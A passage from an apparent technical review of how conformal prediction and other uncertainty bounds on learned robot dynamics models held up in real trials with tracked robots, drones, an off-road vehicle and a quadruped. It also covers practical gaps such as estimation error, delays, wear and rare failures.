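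The bound rises after a miss and falls after a success, much as in the method of Gibbs and Candès. With a step size of a tenth of the largest possible score, the theorem limits misses to a fraction α + 11/W of any W consecutive steps. The researchers set α to 20%, so the limit over 40 steps, or four seconds, is 47.5%. In the two runs they plotted, average coverage was above the 80% target.

The robot walked around a triangle, a rectangle and a hexagon, three times each, with speed settings close to those in the training data and again with a much wider range. It generally finished closer to its starting point, but took slightly longer, than when its controller used the prediction without the bound. The distance between start and finish was the only measure of accuracy, because the researchers had no independent record of the robot's position. With three repeats per method, there is a 10%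 probability that every run of one method would beat every run of the other by chance, even if the two were equally good.

The trials are evidence that calibrated warnings can gate a real robot's actions. The quadcopter's warnings depend on its state, and the quadruped's depend on its recent observations and commands. Neither study bounds the errors of a learned dynamics model, so the trials are not evidence that such a bound would hold on a real robot.

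### Trials with models of the robot's motion

Wei (2024), in *Data-Driven Safety-Critical Autonomy in Unknown, Unstructured, and Dynamic Environments*, comes closer to testing such a bound. Wei modelled a tracked robot with simple physics that left out slipping and delays, then drove the robot in figures of eight on rubber and on foam, with and without its flippers, for about five minutes in each of the four set-ups. Wei used conformal prediction to turn the differences between the model and the real motion into a bound, computed from it how far the robot could stray from its plan, and enlarged the obstacles on the robot's map accordingly.

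When Wei placed crates on the course, the robot hit them if it planned without the bounds. With the bounds, it completed the course in all four set-ups. The robot also stayed closer to its intended path when Wei allowed a higher failure rate, so the bounds gave direct control over the trade-off between safety and progress.

In a separate experiment, Wei fitted a Gaussian process to a drone's disturbances and used it to estimate a limit that the disturbances should stay below 95% of the time. When the controller took this limit into account, the drone completed its four test courses in about half the time. Accounting for model error can therefore speed up a robot whose original controller tracks its path badly.

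Gibson and colleagues tested a learned model on a full-size off-road vehicle. The model combines physics equations with neural networks and predicts a normal distribution for the vehicle's motion over the next five seconds. For each moment in that period, the planner scores nine points spread across the distribution and uses the worst score. Uncertainty therefore barely affects the score in an open field, but in a narrow gap the vehicle must slow down until the distribution fits through.

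On one 3.3 km drive through fields, trees and trails, the vehicle averaged 6.2 m/s. It stopped at a creek because reflections from the water produced a false ditch in its map, and a safety problem with the vehicle following it ended the run. Even if the drive counts as failure-free, the true failure rate could be as high as 0.9 per kilometre at 95% confidence. The vehicle also passed between a tree and a ditch more than a metre deep, where an earlier version without uncertainty-based planning had rolled over.

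The researchers measured the cost of caution by driving the same trails with two uncertainty settings, one twice as large as the other:

| Trail section | Larger uncertainty | Smaller uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 km | 204 s | 179 s |
| 1 km | 99 s | 93 s |

The larger setting added 14% to the first time and 6% to the second. A speed limiter intervened more often with the smaller setting, so the difference might have been larger without the limiter. But each setting had only one run, and the comparison does not show how much the larger setting improved safety.

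Such a test is difficult to repeat because the vehicle flattens grass and bushes, which would give a planner tested second the advantage of a clearer path. Gibson and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing planners on established trails. They also selected their examples from areas where the vehicle's perception worked well, so the results do not give an overall failure rate. During the wider project, hitting ditches too fast was the main cause of serious damage.

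The model estimates only aleatoric uncertainty and probably learns an average over the different terrains in its training data. In a muddy field, the vehicle slid sideways at up to 5 m/s, which the model could not anticipate because it received no information about the mud. The planner left a wide margin to the side during the slide, and the vehicle hit nothing. This is encouraging, but a narrow trail might not have had room for that margin.

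### What simulation leaves out

Most of the guarantees assume that the robot knows its current state exactly. A real robot has to estimate its state, so the measured model error also includes the estimation errors from before and after the move. If the true model error has a standard deviation of 1 cm and each position estimate adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 cm, the measured error has a standard deviation of 3 cm. Calibration then makes the prediction regions wider than necessary, which errs on the side of caution.

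A constant offset is more dangerous. If every position estimate is 10 cm too far to the left, the offset cancels when the robot compares its positions before and after a move, so calibration cannot detect it. The robot still passes 10 cm too close to obstacles to its right on a fixed map. Feldman et al. and Wei reduced estimation errors with motion-capture cameras, which are rarely available outside a laboratory. Huang et al. tested a more portable remedy, which was to slow the robot before its position estimate failed.

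Delays break the assumptions that the robot acts on its current state and that its commands take effect immediately. Gibson's vehicle travels more than 20 cm at its average trail speed during the 20 ms delay in its position estimate. Wei calibrated on the real robot, so that the bound included the effects of delays. Gibson and colleagues instead modelled the delays in the brakes, steering and engine. Training these models together with the rest of the vehicle model improved predictions more than any other change they tried, although they tested this only on recorded data.

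Actuator limits can invalidate a tube that relies on feedback, because the motors may be unable to deliver the necessary correction. Wei's guarantee applies only if the corrected command stays within the robot's limits of 2 m/s and 2 radians per second. The robot can check this before it moves, but reducing an excessive command to the limit does not restore the guarantee. CP-SLS-MPC includes such limits in its planning, but has done so only in simulation so far.

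As a robot wears, the errors measured during calibration gradually become less representative of the errors it makes later. The trials above were too short to measure this effect, as the 30 quadcopter flights lasted only 12.5 minutes in total. Recalibrating is a practical remedy for a robot like Wei's, which needed only five minutes of driving per set-up. An adaptive bound could also adjust to gradual wear, but Huang and colleagues tested theirs on changes in speed, not on an ageing robot.

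Rare events are difficult to account for even without wear, because a strict guarantee depends on the few largest errors in the data. The table shows how far Wei's robot could stray from its plan at three allowed failure rates.

| Set-up | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber, with flippers | 8 cm | 9 cm | 26 cm |
| Foam, with flippers | 7 cm | 9 cm | 232 cm |
| Rubber, without flippers | 7 cm | 9 cm | 62 cm |
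| Foam, without flippers | 8 cm | 9 cm | 177 cm |

Wei used 3,000 sampled errors, so the 0.1% bound depends on the third largest error under the usual conformal formula. Some of the outliers came from mistakes in processing the robot's heading, not from its motion. Others may reflect real differences between slow and fast driving, and Wei suggests making the bound depend on the state and command.

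A bound cannot account for a type of failure that is missing from the data. Feldman and colleagues showed this in simulation by recording collisions on only one side of a room. They allowed a miss rate of 5%, but the actual rate rose sharply as more flights started on the other side. When a quarter of the recorded failures came from that side, the miss rate stayed near 5%. Collecting a few examples of each type of failure therefore worked in simulation, but on a physical robot it could mean causing collisions on purpose.

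Wei avoided this danger by measuring model errors without obstacles and adding the crates later. The successful runs suggest that this robot's errors stayed similar when it steered around the crates.

*Learned Perceptive Forward Dynamics Model for Safe and Platform-aware Robotic Navigation* (2025) uses simulation for data that would be dangerous to collect on a real robot, and real recordings for the rest. The researchers trained a network to predict the path and failure risk of ANYmal, a four-legged robot, then fine-tuned it on real walks in forest, in snow and on pavement. Fine-tuning reduced the average position error by 30% to 34%. But an operator guided the robot safely during the walks, so the recordings contained no collisions for the network to learn from.

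The failure predictions therefore still depend on simulation. In simulated environments with obstacles, the network missed about 13% of the action sequences that led to failure. The researchers acknowledge that simulated failures do not perfectly match real ones, and they show examples of planning on the real robot but report no success rate. The network also does not estimate its epistemic uncertainty, and the researchers plan to add such an estimate with an ensemble.
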